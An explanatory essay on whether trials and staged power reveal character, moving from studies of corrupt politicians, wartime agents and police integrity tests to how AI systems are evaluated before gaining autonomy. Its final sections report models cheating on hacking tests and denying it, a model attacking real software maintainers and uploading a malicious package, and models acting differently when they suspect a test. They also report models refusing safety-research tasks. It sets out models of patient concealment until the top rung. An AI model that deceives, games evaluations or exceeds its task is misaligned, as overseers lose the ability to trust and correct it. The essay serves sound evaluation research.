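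Both results make sense if people go where they expect to get what they want. A government job that offers bribes and an easy life attracts people who want those things, while one that offers modest pay and the chance to be useful attracts others. An institution therefore has some control over the base rate of dishonesty among its applicants before it vets any of them. Cutting that rate from 20% to 5% would help many agencies more than a better questionnaire would. But it would take a long time, because applicants would have to believe that the job had changed.

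Wanting power may itself also be a warning sign. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports an experiment in which people who received power became more inclined to exploit others and feel entitled to special treatment. Nicole Mead, who led the research, said the harm is worst when power goes to those who want it most. But Mead (2018) used testosterone to identify the people at risk, following Bendahan's result, and a hormone level is a very indirect measure of ambition. Rejecting everyone who wants power would also leave too few candidates to fill most offices.

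### Winners and runners-up in India

*The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) studies the effect of holding office by comparing people who all sought it. Candidates in Indian elections have had to disclose their assets since 2003. When the winner and the runner-up in a constituency both stood again at the next election, the researchers could compare how much richer each had become since the last one.

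The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than the losers'. If a winner and a loser started with equal wealth and the loser's grew by 10% a year, the winner would be about 14% to 25% richer after a five-year term. The gain came mainly from politicians who became ministers, whose assets grew 13 to 29 points a year faster than the losers'.

Runners-up are a much better comparison group than most vetting institutions get. They wanted the same job in the same place at the same time, and many voters thought them fit for it. The researchers also looked at very close elections, where a little luck could have changed the result. The winners' extra wealth is hard to explain by greedier people going into politics, because the losers had gone into politics too.

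The comparison with ministers is weaker because party leaders choose ministers, and may choose people who were already better at making money. The study also relies on what candidates declared. Corrupt winners have more reason than honest losers to under-report their wealth, so the true gap could be larger. Some of the declared gain, however, may be lawful. The study also leaves out candidates who never stood again, including any whom a scandal had driven out.

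Even if the extra wealth came from corruption, the study does not show whether office changed the winners. The losers might have taken the same bribes if offered them. To distinguish a change in character from a change in opportunity, researchers would have to follow politicians after they left office and test them in situations they had also faced before taking it. Politicians whom office had changed should behave worse in those situations than they used to, while those who had only taken advantage of an opportunity should behave much as before.

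### From a student laboratory to high office

The Swiss leaders were about 21 years old, held power for part of a day at most, and took home an average of $59, so the study is not a small-scale model of ruling a country. But the differences do not all point the same way, so we cannot assume that real power has worse effects.

The experiments may greatly underestimate how far power changes people. A ruler has years to get used to obedience, his subordinates flatter him and keep bad news from him, and he can promote those who agree with him. The experiments had none of this. Other features of the payout experiments may exaggerate the effect. Their leaders were anonymous and could not be punished, and their followers could not answer back, whereas most officials have colleagues, auditors and a reputation to protect. Students may also take points from strangers in a game more readily than they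 would take money from people they know.

The people studied also differ from those who seek power. Random appointment lets researchers conclude that power caused the change, but their subjects never sought the job and nobody chose them for it. Someone who has spent 20 years working towards high office may have learned to resist temptation in smaller posts, or may have been waiting for a chance to give in.

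The Indian evidence is closer to real office, but a nurse who skips work and a minister who gets rich are fairly ordinary cases of seeking personal gain. Neither study is about starting a war, imprisoning opponents or dismantling a constitution. A ruler may do these things from conviction and never take a bribe, so a test of honesty with money might miss the danger.

Power is not the only reason people turn bad after passing a check. Aldrich Ames, for example, was in debt when he began selling secrets. Age, grief and illness also change people, so an old assessment becomes less reliable even if the person is never promoted.

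The claim that power reveals character has some support. People who cheat for small sums, or score badly for honesty when they have nothing to gain by lying, seem somewhat more likely to misbehave later, so it is reasonable to prefer the candidate with the better record. But there is little reliable support for the stronger claim that honest people can be trusted with power because it only brings out what was already there.

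There is good evidence that people behave worse when they have more discretion and less to fear, but much less evidence that power permanently changes their character. Institutions can often act without knowing which has happened. An auditor can catch a minister taking bribes, and a prime minister can sack him, whether he was always willing to take them or became willing in office. The difference matters more after he leaves office, because he may be safe in a job without such opportunities if he only took advantage of them, but may still be a risk there if power changed him.

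## Can trials and small grants of power show how someone will use more?

The Swiss students who led groups became more selfish as researchers gave them more power, and the researchers could not tell from an honesty questionnaire who would resist. An institution could instead give a candidate a little power, watch how they use it, and then decide whether to give them more. Examiners in Plato's Republic do something similar when they expose future guardians to terrors and pleasures. Modern institutions have run mock missions, secretly tempted people at work, and promoted candidates through a series of real posts.

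These trials reveal more about ability than about intentions. Someone who cannot do a job will usually fail a realistic test of it, but a dishonest person can pass an honesty test by waiting to cheat until the prize is large enough.

### Mock missions for wartime agents

In 1943 the US Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime agency for espionage and sabotage, heard that many of the people it had sent abroad could not cope with the danger, so it asked psychologists to assess recruits before they left. *The Office of Strategic Services Psychological Selection Program* (Banks, 1995) describes Station S, a country estate outside Washington where candidates spent three and a half days in army fatigues pretending to be someone else.

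In one test, interrogators attacked a candidate's cover story and then told him curtly that he had failed. He reported to another room, where a friendly member of staff invited him to relax and talk about the experience, but was really there to see whether he would drop his cover. In another test, he had ten minutes to build a large wooden structure with two helpers who were secretly working for the psychologists. One was useless and the other insulted him. Nobody finished, and several candidates attacked the helpers.

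The psychologists later compared their ratings with appraisals of how people had performed overseas, and published the results in *Assessment of Men* (1948). The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The staff most trusted the appraisals they made by visiting the field and interviewing an agent's colleagues. Those appraisals had a correlation of 0.37 with the ratings from Station S and 0.53 with those from Station W, a one-day programme in Washington that mostly assessed executives and office workers. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in appraised performance that the ratings could account for, about 14% and 28%. The staff admitted that none of their calculations "demonstrates that our system of assessment was of great value".

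The appraisals were partly to blame, because the staff's four methods of appraisal correlated with one another at only 0.46 to 0.59. If two methods correlate at about 0.5, even a perfect forecast would probably correlate with either of them at only about 0.7. Most people who did badly in the assessment also never went overseas, so the staff could not see how they would have performed.

The psychologists also knew too little about the jobs. They thought this was why three days of testing had predicted no better than one, since knowing more about a man doesn't help if nobody knows what his post will demand. At a camp in Ceylon, recruits spent a lot of time learning to use a compass, which turned out to be dangerous contraband for a local agent to carry. Many people ended up in a different job from the one the psychologists had in mind. Among 31 people from Station S who got the intended job,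 the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.19 for everyone appraised by the same method.

The ratings of separate traits are more discouraging for anyone interested in trustworthiness. The typical correlation with later appraisals was 0.32 for intelligence, 0.16 for leadership and only 0.08 for emotional stability, although the staff had designed the three-day programme largely to test temperament and how people got on with others.

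Banks is more favourable and judges the programme at least moderately successful. He points out that only 2 of the 2,372 people assessed at Station S had a psychiatric breakdown serious enough to remove them from duty, about a third of the rate for the OSS as a whole. But the overall rate would have produced about six breakdowns, a difference of four people, and the 2,372 include candidates the OSS rejected. On the other hand, Station S assessed many of the agents bound for enemy territory, who should have had more breakdowns than average.

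One small comparison also favours the programme. A branch of the OSS named its 12 best and 16 worst observers of enemy forces. Station S had assessed all 12 of the best, while ten of the worst had never been assessed at all. The comparison is only suggestive, since the other six of the worst had all passed their assessments.

The psychologists at the camp in Ceylon also tried to keep candidates from putting on a performance. They hid their assessment inside a three-week training course and posed as instructors. Police forces have taken this idea further.

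### Secretly tempting the police

In an integrity test, investigators secretly stage an opportunity for a police officer to misbehave. They may hand him a "lost" wallet full of cash and see whether he turns it in. In one New York test, an undercover officer pretended to be drunk in an illegally parked car. The investigators were testing a particular officer, but his partner took $20. The police commissioner dismissed the partner, though a court later ordered a lesser penalty.

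A failed integrity test is much stronger evidence than a failed polygraph, because the investigator sees the officer take the money and does not have to infer dishonesty from his heartbeat. An honest officer is also unlikely to fail an integrity test just because he is nervous.

The results are harder to interpret for a whole force. City Journal's *Good Cops* describes a New York programme that varied the usual methods, and reports that four officers failed. One was reprimanded, another faced charges, and two cases were still open. How worrying four failures are depends on how many officers were tested and whether investigators picked them at random or already suspected them. A high failure rate among suspects may only show that the suspicions were sound. Outside review helps because a department that grades its own tests may be tempted to make them easy. The New York City Commission to Combat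 Police Corruption, an independent monitor, had reviewed the department's testing programme, according to its *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001).

According to City Journal, the department tried to keep its programme secret to make it more effective, and most officers had not heard of it until the *New York Times* wrote about it. Secrecy helps investigators catch people. Knowing that any wallet might be a test helps to deter them, but it also makes a pass weaker evidence of how they would act if they didn't suspect a test.

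Suppose a corrupt officer stands to gain g from a theft and would lose L, mainly his career, if the opportunity turned out to be a test. If a share t of such opportunities are tests, and he has nothing else to fear, he should steal when

t/(1 − t) < g/L

Suppose a police officer's career is worth $1 million to him, he would lose it if he failed a test, and one in 100 opportunities to take money is a test. Judged by money alone, he should take the money only if it is more than 1/99 of what he could lose. He should therefore leave a wallet containing $200 alone, since that is only 1/5,000 of the value of his career, but accept a bribe of $200,000, which is 1/5. The tests have made him honest about small sums, but his clean record with wallets is almost no evidence of what he would do if a drug dealer offered to make him rich. The department cannot easily fix this by testing him with larger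 sums, since an officer who finds $200,000 on a car seat may well guess who put it there.

### The Roman ladder of offices

Promoting people through real posts avoids the need for a convincing fake test. In the late Roman Republic, an ambitious politician first became a quaestor, who mostly handled public money, then a praetor, who ran courts and might govern a province, and finally one of the two consuls who headed the state. In 81 BC the dictator Sulla fixed the order and the minimum ages, which were about 30, 39 and 42. Each man held office for a year, alongside colleagues who could obstruct him. Rome elected 20 quaestors a year but only eight praetors and two consuls, so voters had several chances to reject a man after seeing him in office.

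The ladder did not keep out men who would seize the state. Sulla had climbed it before he marched an army on Rome in 88 BC. Julius Caesar held every main office on it, commanded armies in Gaul for most of a decade, and then invaded Italy in 49 BC when the Senate told him to give up his command. Pompey skipped the lower offices and became consul in 70 BC by special permission. When he came home in 62 BC from a long war in the east, many Romans feared he would take power, but he disbanded his army.

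Three famous men cannot show whether Rome's ladder of offices improved the average consul. But they do reveal a gap in what it tested, because none of the annual offices in the city gave a man years of command over soldiers who depended on him for their rewards. Caesar may have changed in Gaul, or he may always have been willing to fight for power but lacked an army until then.

### When a bad candidate should wait

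Strategic concealment is the main threat to any trial that leads to promotion, and a simple model shows when it pays. Suppose a bad candidate who betrays the institution when the stakes are s gains s, and the relationship ends. Each time he behaves well for a round, the stakes grow by a factor r. He is impatient, so a gain in the next round is worth only d times as much to him as the same gain now. His choice is then between two payoffs:

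betraying now: s

waiting one round: d × r × s

He should wait whenever d × r is greater than 1. If d is 0.9, he should wait when the stakes grow by more than about 11% a round. The table shows what betrayal in each round is worth to him at the start, if the stakes begin at 1 and the ladder has ten rungs.

| Round in which he betrays | Stakes double each round | Stakes grow 5% each round |
|---|---|---|
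| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 198 | 0.60 |

If the stakes double at each step, an untrustworthy candidate behaves perfectly until he reaches the top rung, then betrays the institution when he can do the most harm. He betrays it at once if the stakes grow by only 5% at each step, while he can do little harm.

An institution should therefore promote people in small steps if it wants to expose the bad ones, but this can take too long. Nine promotions that each double the stakes multiply them by 512. If each promotion raises the stakes by only 5%, the same increase takes about 128 promotions, which at one a year is longer than a human lifetime.

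Competition for promotion makes waiting less attractive. If a candidate has a chance q of moving up and otherwise loses his position, he should wait only if d × q × r is greater than 1. With 20 quaestors and eight praetors a year, a Roman quaestor had at best about a 40% chance of promotion. Even ignoring the years between the two offices, waiting would have been worthwhile only if the stakes rose more than 2.8-fold. The stakes probably did rise that much, since a praetor could go on to govern a province.

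### What a clean record is worth

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a candidate is bad, and he then completes ten rounds without a betrayal. If bad candidates always wait for the top rung, good and bad ones have identical records, and the chance that he is bad is still 5%. But suppose that a bad candidate betrays with a 20% chance in each round. Only 0.8^10, or about 11%, of bad candidates would last ten rounds, so by Bayes' rule the chance that he is bad falls to

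0.05 × 0.107 / (0.05 × 0.107 + 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

The same ten rounds may therefore be excellent evidence or worthless, depending on how bad candidates behave, and the institution can't tell which from the record alone. If it thinks that half of bad candidates wait and half betray at the 20% rate, ten clean rounds lower the chance that a candidate is bad only to about 2.8%. About nine in ten of the bad candidates who are left will be the patient kind, who are the most likely to wait until they reach the top before betraying. The impulsive ones removed by the trial would have done less damage.

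Adding more trial rounds does not help against patient candidates. Raising the stakes more slowly, or making candidates doubt that they will ever reach the highest level of power, is more useful because it changes their incentives.

### Credibility and starting small

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are unknown and who can show reliability only by acting reliably. An enemy may then act like a friend for some time, and Sobel describes when the enemy benefits from exploiting the resulting reputation. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studies two partners who are unsure about each other, set the stakes jointly, and can each betray the other.

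Vetting is more one-sided, because the institution usually sets the stakes and has most of the doubts. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models this case. In each period an employer chooses how much to trust a worker, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the worker cooperates, both earn an amount proportional to the level of trust. If he betrays her, he gets a larger one-off gain, she takes a loss, and the relationship ends. Only he knows how much he would gain from betrayal. Hua and Watson show that the employer can always build a lasting relationship with good workers, no matter how rare they are, by starting with little trust. If she could choose only between full trust and none, she might be unable to trust anyone.

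In their model, unlike the simple one, workers earn money by behaving well. This gives a bad worker another reason to wait, so promotion has to be even slower to expose him. If betrayal is worth 20 rounds' pay and d is 0.9, he should betray at once only if the stakes will grow by less than about 5.6% a round, compared with 11% in the simple model.

The model also defines a good worker as someone who would gain less from betraying his employer than from continuing to work honestly. Such a worker need not have a conscience, and he would become dangerous to his employer if his prospects disappeared.

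Slow promotion is also hard to keep up. In one of Hua and Watson's examples, every bad worker betrays in the first round because the stakes will take about 30 rounds to reach their maximum. Any worker who gets through that round must be good, so the employer has no reason to make him wait for the other 29. But if bad workers expect her to promote him immediately, they will behave well in the first round too, and the test fails. The test works only if she is committed to holding back people she has come to trust, which will be difficult for a ministry with a brilliant deputy and an empty post at the top.

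Hua and Watson look for schedules that the employer would never want to change. Under these schedules, trust rises gradually, and the workers with the most to gain from betrayal reveal themselves first. *Starting Small and Commitment* returns to the case of two uncertain partners and finds, contrary to Watson's earlier result, that good and bad partners separate quickly under the most efficient arrangements.

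### Getting good behaviour or finding out character

In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had students play a game twice with the same anonymous partner. Each could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. Players earned most in total when roughly a third of the stakes came in the first game and the rest in the second. If too little was at stake in the first game, generous players gave up so little that their generosity revealed nothing about them. Players who could choose the split moved towards the same proportion, and earned more than players did when a computer imposed it.

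These results support starting small, but total earnings do not measure how well the first game exposed bad partners. Some selfish players were probably generous at first so that their partners would be generous later. This benefited both sides while it lasted, but it would not reassure an institution that fears a single disastrous betrayal at the end.

*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) conflicts even more sharply with slow promotion. In its model, one person repeatedly gives information to another, who may be biased and may hide the bias to keep receiving information. The greater the possible conflict of interest, the smaller the initial stakes should be and the faster they should grow. Rapid growth gives a biased person a reason to keep behaving well, but in the simple model of betrayal it also allows a bad candidate to go undetected.

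Each recommendation suits its own purpose. A company may be content with a selfish manager who behaves well for 20 years because he hopes to become chief executive, but a country choosing someone to command its army needs to know how that person will act once there is no further promotion to hope for.

### Politicians in their final term

Term limits give some evidence on this question, because a politician who cannot stand again no longer needs to impress voters. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) studied Brazilian mayors, who may serve only two terms in a row. The federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited their spending. Mayors who could still be re-elected misappropriated 27% less than mayors who could not.

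The lottery makes this unusually good evidence about conduct, because mayors could not arrange to avoid the auditors. But the lottery did not decide which mayors were in their final term. Second-term mayors had already won re-election, so they might have been more skilful politicians, or have had longer to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan also compared them with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and still found more corruption among those in their final term. The difference was larger where courts were less likely to punish a mayor, which also suggests that incentives caused it.

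Mayors in their second term stole more than those in their first. Voters may have removed some corrupt mayors after one term, but not enough to make up for the lost incentive of re-election.

The study is weaker evidence about the character of individual mayors. A reduction of 27% means that if mayors in their final term took 100 reais on average, the others took 73. Every mayor might take about a third more in his final term, or most might behave as before while a few who had been waiting take a great deal. Both patterns would produce the same average, but strategic concealment would be the main problem only in the second. Researchers would have to follow the same mayors through both terms to tell which is happening.

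A first term can still reveal something about a governor's competence. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) used differences between American states' term limits to separate the effect of wanting re-election from the effect of voters selecting better governors. State economies grew faster when the governor could stand again, which points to incentives. They also did better under re-elected governors than under first-term ones, other things being equal, which suggests that voters had kept the more competent. As with the wartime agents, a trial seems to reveal ability better than honesty.

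### Power that can be taken back

A trial is much safer if the institution can end it. If an official does the same amount of harm every month, and auditors catch and remove him after three months, he does one-eightieth of the damage he would have done in 20 years. An institution that can act this quickly can risk appointing people it has serious doubts about.

The threshold for rejecting a candidate should therefore depend on whether the post is revocable. In the favourable case above, a candidate with ten clean rounds still had a 0.6% chance of being bad, or odds of about 1 to 177. If a bad appointment to a revocable post does 50 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the institution should refuse only candidates whose odds of being bad are above 1 to 50, so it should appoint him. If the power is irrevocable and misuse would do 5,000 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, it should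 refuse anyone whose odds are above 1 to 5,000. His odds are far above that, so it should refuse him even though the trial worked and his record was perfect.

A firm faces a milder version of this choice when it is considering an investment it cannot recover with a foreign supplier and can place a small trial order first. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models this decision. The trial is most worthwhile when the supplier's prospects are middling, because the firm should invest immediately with a very promising supplier and reject a hopeless one without a trial. It is also more worthwhile when the large project is risky and other suppliers are hard to find. But the trial order tests whether the supplier can do the work, so a capable supplier who planned to cheat after the investment would pass.

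An institution that can remove someone may still be unable to undo the harm he has done. An agency can cancel a spy's clearance in a minute, but the foreign government will still have the secrets he sold. In other cases, the officeholder gains control of the means of removing him. The Senate had the legal right to replace Caesar in Gaul, but by 49 BC he had the better army. The important promotion is the one after which the institution can no longer enforce a decision to remove him. It may look ordinary at the time, as it did to Stalin's colleagues, who thought they were giving him an administrative post.

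An institution can sometimes avoid that point by dividing control, so that the person who commands the soldiers does not also pay them or choose their officers. It can also set a fixed term, which limits how long a bad official can do harm. But as the Brazilian mayors show, a fixed term also lets an official know when he has nothing more to gain by behaving well. Auditing officials most closely in their last year, and prosecuting them after they leave, would restore some of the incentive. But an official who expects to go to prison when his term ends also has a strong reason not to leave. Caesar kept his army after his enemies, according to the Roman biographer Suetonius, threatened to put him on trial once he gave up his command.

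## What is checked today before an AI system gets more autonomy?

An AI system's autonomy is the range of actions it may take without a person approving each one. A coding agent, for example, is a model that carries out tasks by running commands itself, and a company gives it more autonomy by letting it work overnight without asking permission at every step. Before giving a system more autonomy, developers usually test the model, and they may also widen access in stages or let outsiders inspect the evidence.

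*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Tests of what a model can do measure its means, while tests of how it tends to behave come closest to measuring its motive. Opportunity depends on which systems the model can reach and who is watching it.

An AI model usually first gets substantial autonomy inside the company that built it. According to Delaney and colleagues, developers use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before release, and used GPT-4 this way for about six months. During that time, a model may have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's own code. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, but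 neither law sets a minimum standard for what the plan must contain.

### Tests of what a model can do

A capability test measures whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. For hacking, testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data, the "flag". The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also uses ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to attack. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these longer attacks from start to finish.

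It is very reassuring when a model fails such a test, because a model that cannot break into a network will not do so, whatever its inclinations. But testers have to give the model a fair chance to succeed. UK AISI found that agents look more capable when they can use more computing power, so a test that allows too little can make a dangerous model look safe. Cheating also distorts the scores. All five leading models that the institute tested for cheating on hacking tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

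As models improve, more of them can carry out an attack. Once a model can, its developer has to argue either that it won't or that something else will stop it.

### Tests of how a model tends to behave

A behavioural test, or alignment evaluation, measures whether a model stays within the limits people have set for it. Testers give it a task in a setting where it could do something forbidden, and count how often it does. A second AI model often simulates the outside world by generating a plausible response to each command, so the tested model's actions have no real effects. Testers may also read the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working.

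Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). They found no confirmed sabotage, but the models often refused to do the work. UK AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises before OpenAI released it. The model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models had (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The testers had switched off its classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts, and a customer would see less of it.

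### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Staged access means giving a system a little freedom or a few users at first, and more later. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the system's decisions after it makes them. After that, they check a weekly sample.

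According to Becker's, the system in the pilot moves up a stage after it has handled enough patients, based on what physicians found when they checked its work. If they find no mistakes in the first 100 patients, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3%. After 500 patients without a mistake, it would be below 0.6%. A system that makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200 would have a 61% chance of getting through the first stage without one, but only an 8% chance of getting through the first two.

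So the first stage is fairly weak evidence for removing the physician's prior approval, but the stakes are low. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, and a physician who spots a bad prescription a few days late can usually still change it. The trial also closely resembles the later work, since the system will still be treating acne.

Counting patients is not enough, because a system could make ten mistakes in its first 100 patients and still reach that count. A lot therefore depends on what Utah does when physicians find errors.

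### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic did not plan to sell Claude Mythos Preview generally, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, according to Delaney and colleagues. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

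Outsiders partly confirmed this. UK AISI found a significant improvement on its multi-step attack simulations. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had restricted a model of this class two months earlier because it was good at hacking, so the case for the wider release seems to have depended mainly on the safeguards.

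This is a reasonable basis for a release, because how the model itself would behave matters less if the filters work. But testers routinely switch the filters off, and in July they saw how a model of this class behaves without them.

### The July incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine hacking test, according to its *Incident Report*. The testers had deliberately given the models access to the open internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting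 it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic had meanwhile found similar incidents in its own tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic concluded that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The behavioural tests failed because nobody had thought to run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. The filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, however, which supports Anthropic's decision to rely on those filters for the general release.

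In October, researchers at the institute tried to find out why the model had behaved as it did in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They went back to the point just before the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or stopped and questioned it.

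After about four edits, when asked, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. When the summary included an added section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An examiner who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would therefore have been badly misled. Six of the seven models, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when questioned, that attacking would cause harm. But the size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

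### Did the model think it was all a simulation?

During the original attack, Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted this as the explanation for its own incidents, but later said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on its statements.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to carry on. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers use such files. Mythos 5 made more of these bad inferences than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All the clearly invalid arguments also supported the conclusion that the target was fake. If the model had just been confused, some of its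 mistakes should have favoured stopping.

This is good evidence that the reasoning was biased, but weaker evidence about the cause. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they did not have access to the training details. Anthropic had access but could not find a single root cause.

### Newer models and the problem of being watched

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

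| Model | Share of runs in which it tried |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the fall from Mythos 5 to the later Claude models reflects better behaviour and how much reflects better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later models were much more likely to suspect one.

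A simple model shows why this matters. Let a be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, and suppose that it never attacks in those. Let r be how often it attacks in the others. Then

attack rate in the test = (1 − a) × r

As a hypothetical example, a model that suspects a test in 90% of runs and attacks only in 10% of the others would have a measured attack rate of 1%. If it suspected nothing in real use, it might attack at ten times the rate measured in testing. This could happen without the model planning anything, although strategic concealment would produce the same figures.

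Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous in a test than it would be in a real setting. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the responses to its commands were fabricated. It was right, and it might attack less if it believed its surroundings were real. The researchers still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model claims to be in a simulation, because Mythos 5 made that claim when it was dealing with real people.

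GPT-5.5's clean score is less reassuring for a different reason. When it did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, not the harm or the limits of the task. It might do worse in an exercise where the attack is easier to carry out.

Scores also depend heavily on how testers build the exercise. In Anthropic's own simulation of the software library incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models scored 1% or less in the institute's exercises. Both sets of testers found the newer models better than Mythos 5, which is some evidence that they are. But there is no good way to tell whether Opus 5 would misbehave closer to 1% or 30% of the time in a real job.

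### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Because testers cannot think of every situation, developers hope good behaviour learned in some situations will carry over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) found that it sometimes does. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training the models on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

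Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These claims are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training can carry over, while Lindsey is describing what often happens. In *Teaching Claude Why*, training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits, which supports Lindsey's claim. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes a particular test may therefore make the test useless without making the model safer.

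The July incident fits Lindsey's account better. Mythos 5 could say that the attack was wrong, so its training had carried over to answering questions, but apparently not to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. However, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. That is encouraging, but one test covers only a small sample of the situations a model will meet in use.

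### How independent are the outside assessors?

Developers have an interest in approving their own models, so some now let outsiders examine the evidence. In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models would commit sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the company's drafts and its answers to further questions. An assessor working this way can find flaws in the company's argument but may never learn of evidence the company left out.

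A year later, Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six staff have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, though its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

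In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly criticised Anthropic, finding that part of a company risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and whose questions were too coarse.

Redactions are a more serious limit than they may sound. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, and METR was free to disclose that redactions had affected important evidence, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

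The problem is worse for some subjects than for others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* looked at the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of them redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. A study of how fast companies' research is going would probably involve more commercial secrets.

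OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (mid-November 2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If an assessor found a problem a week before a model's launch and agreed to wait two months, customers would use the model for more than seven weeks before they could read about the problem.

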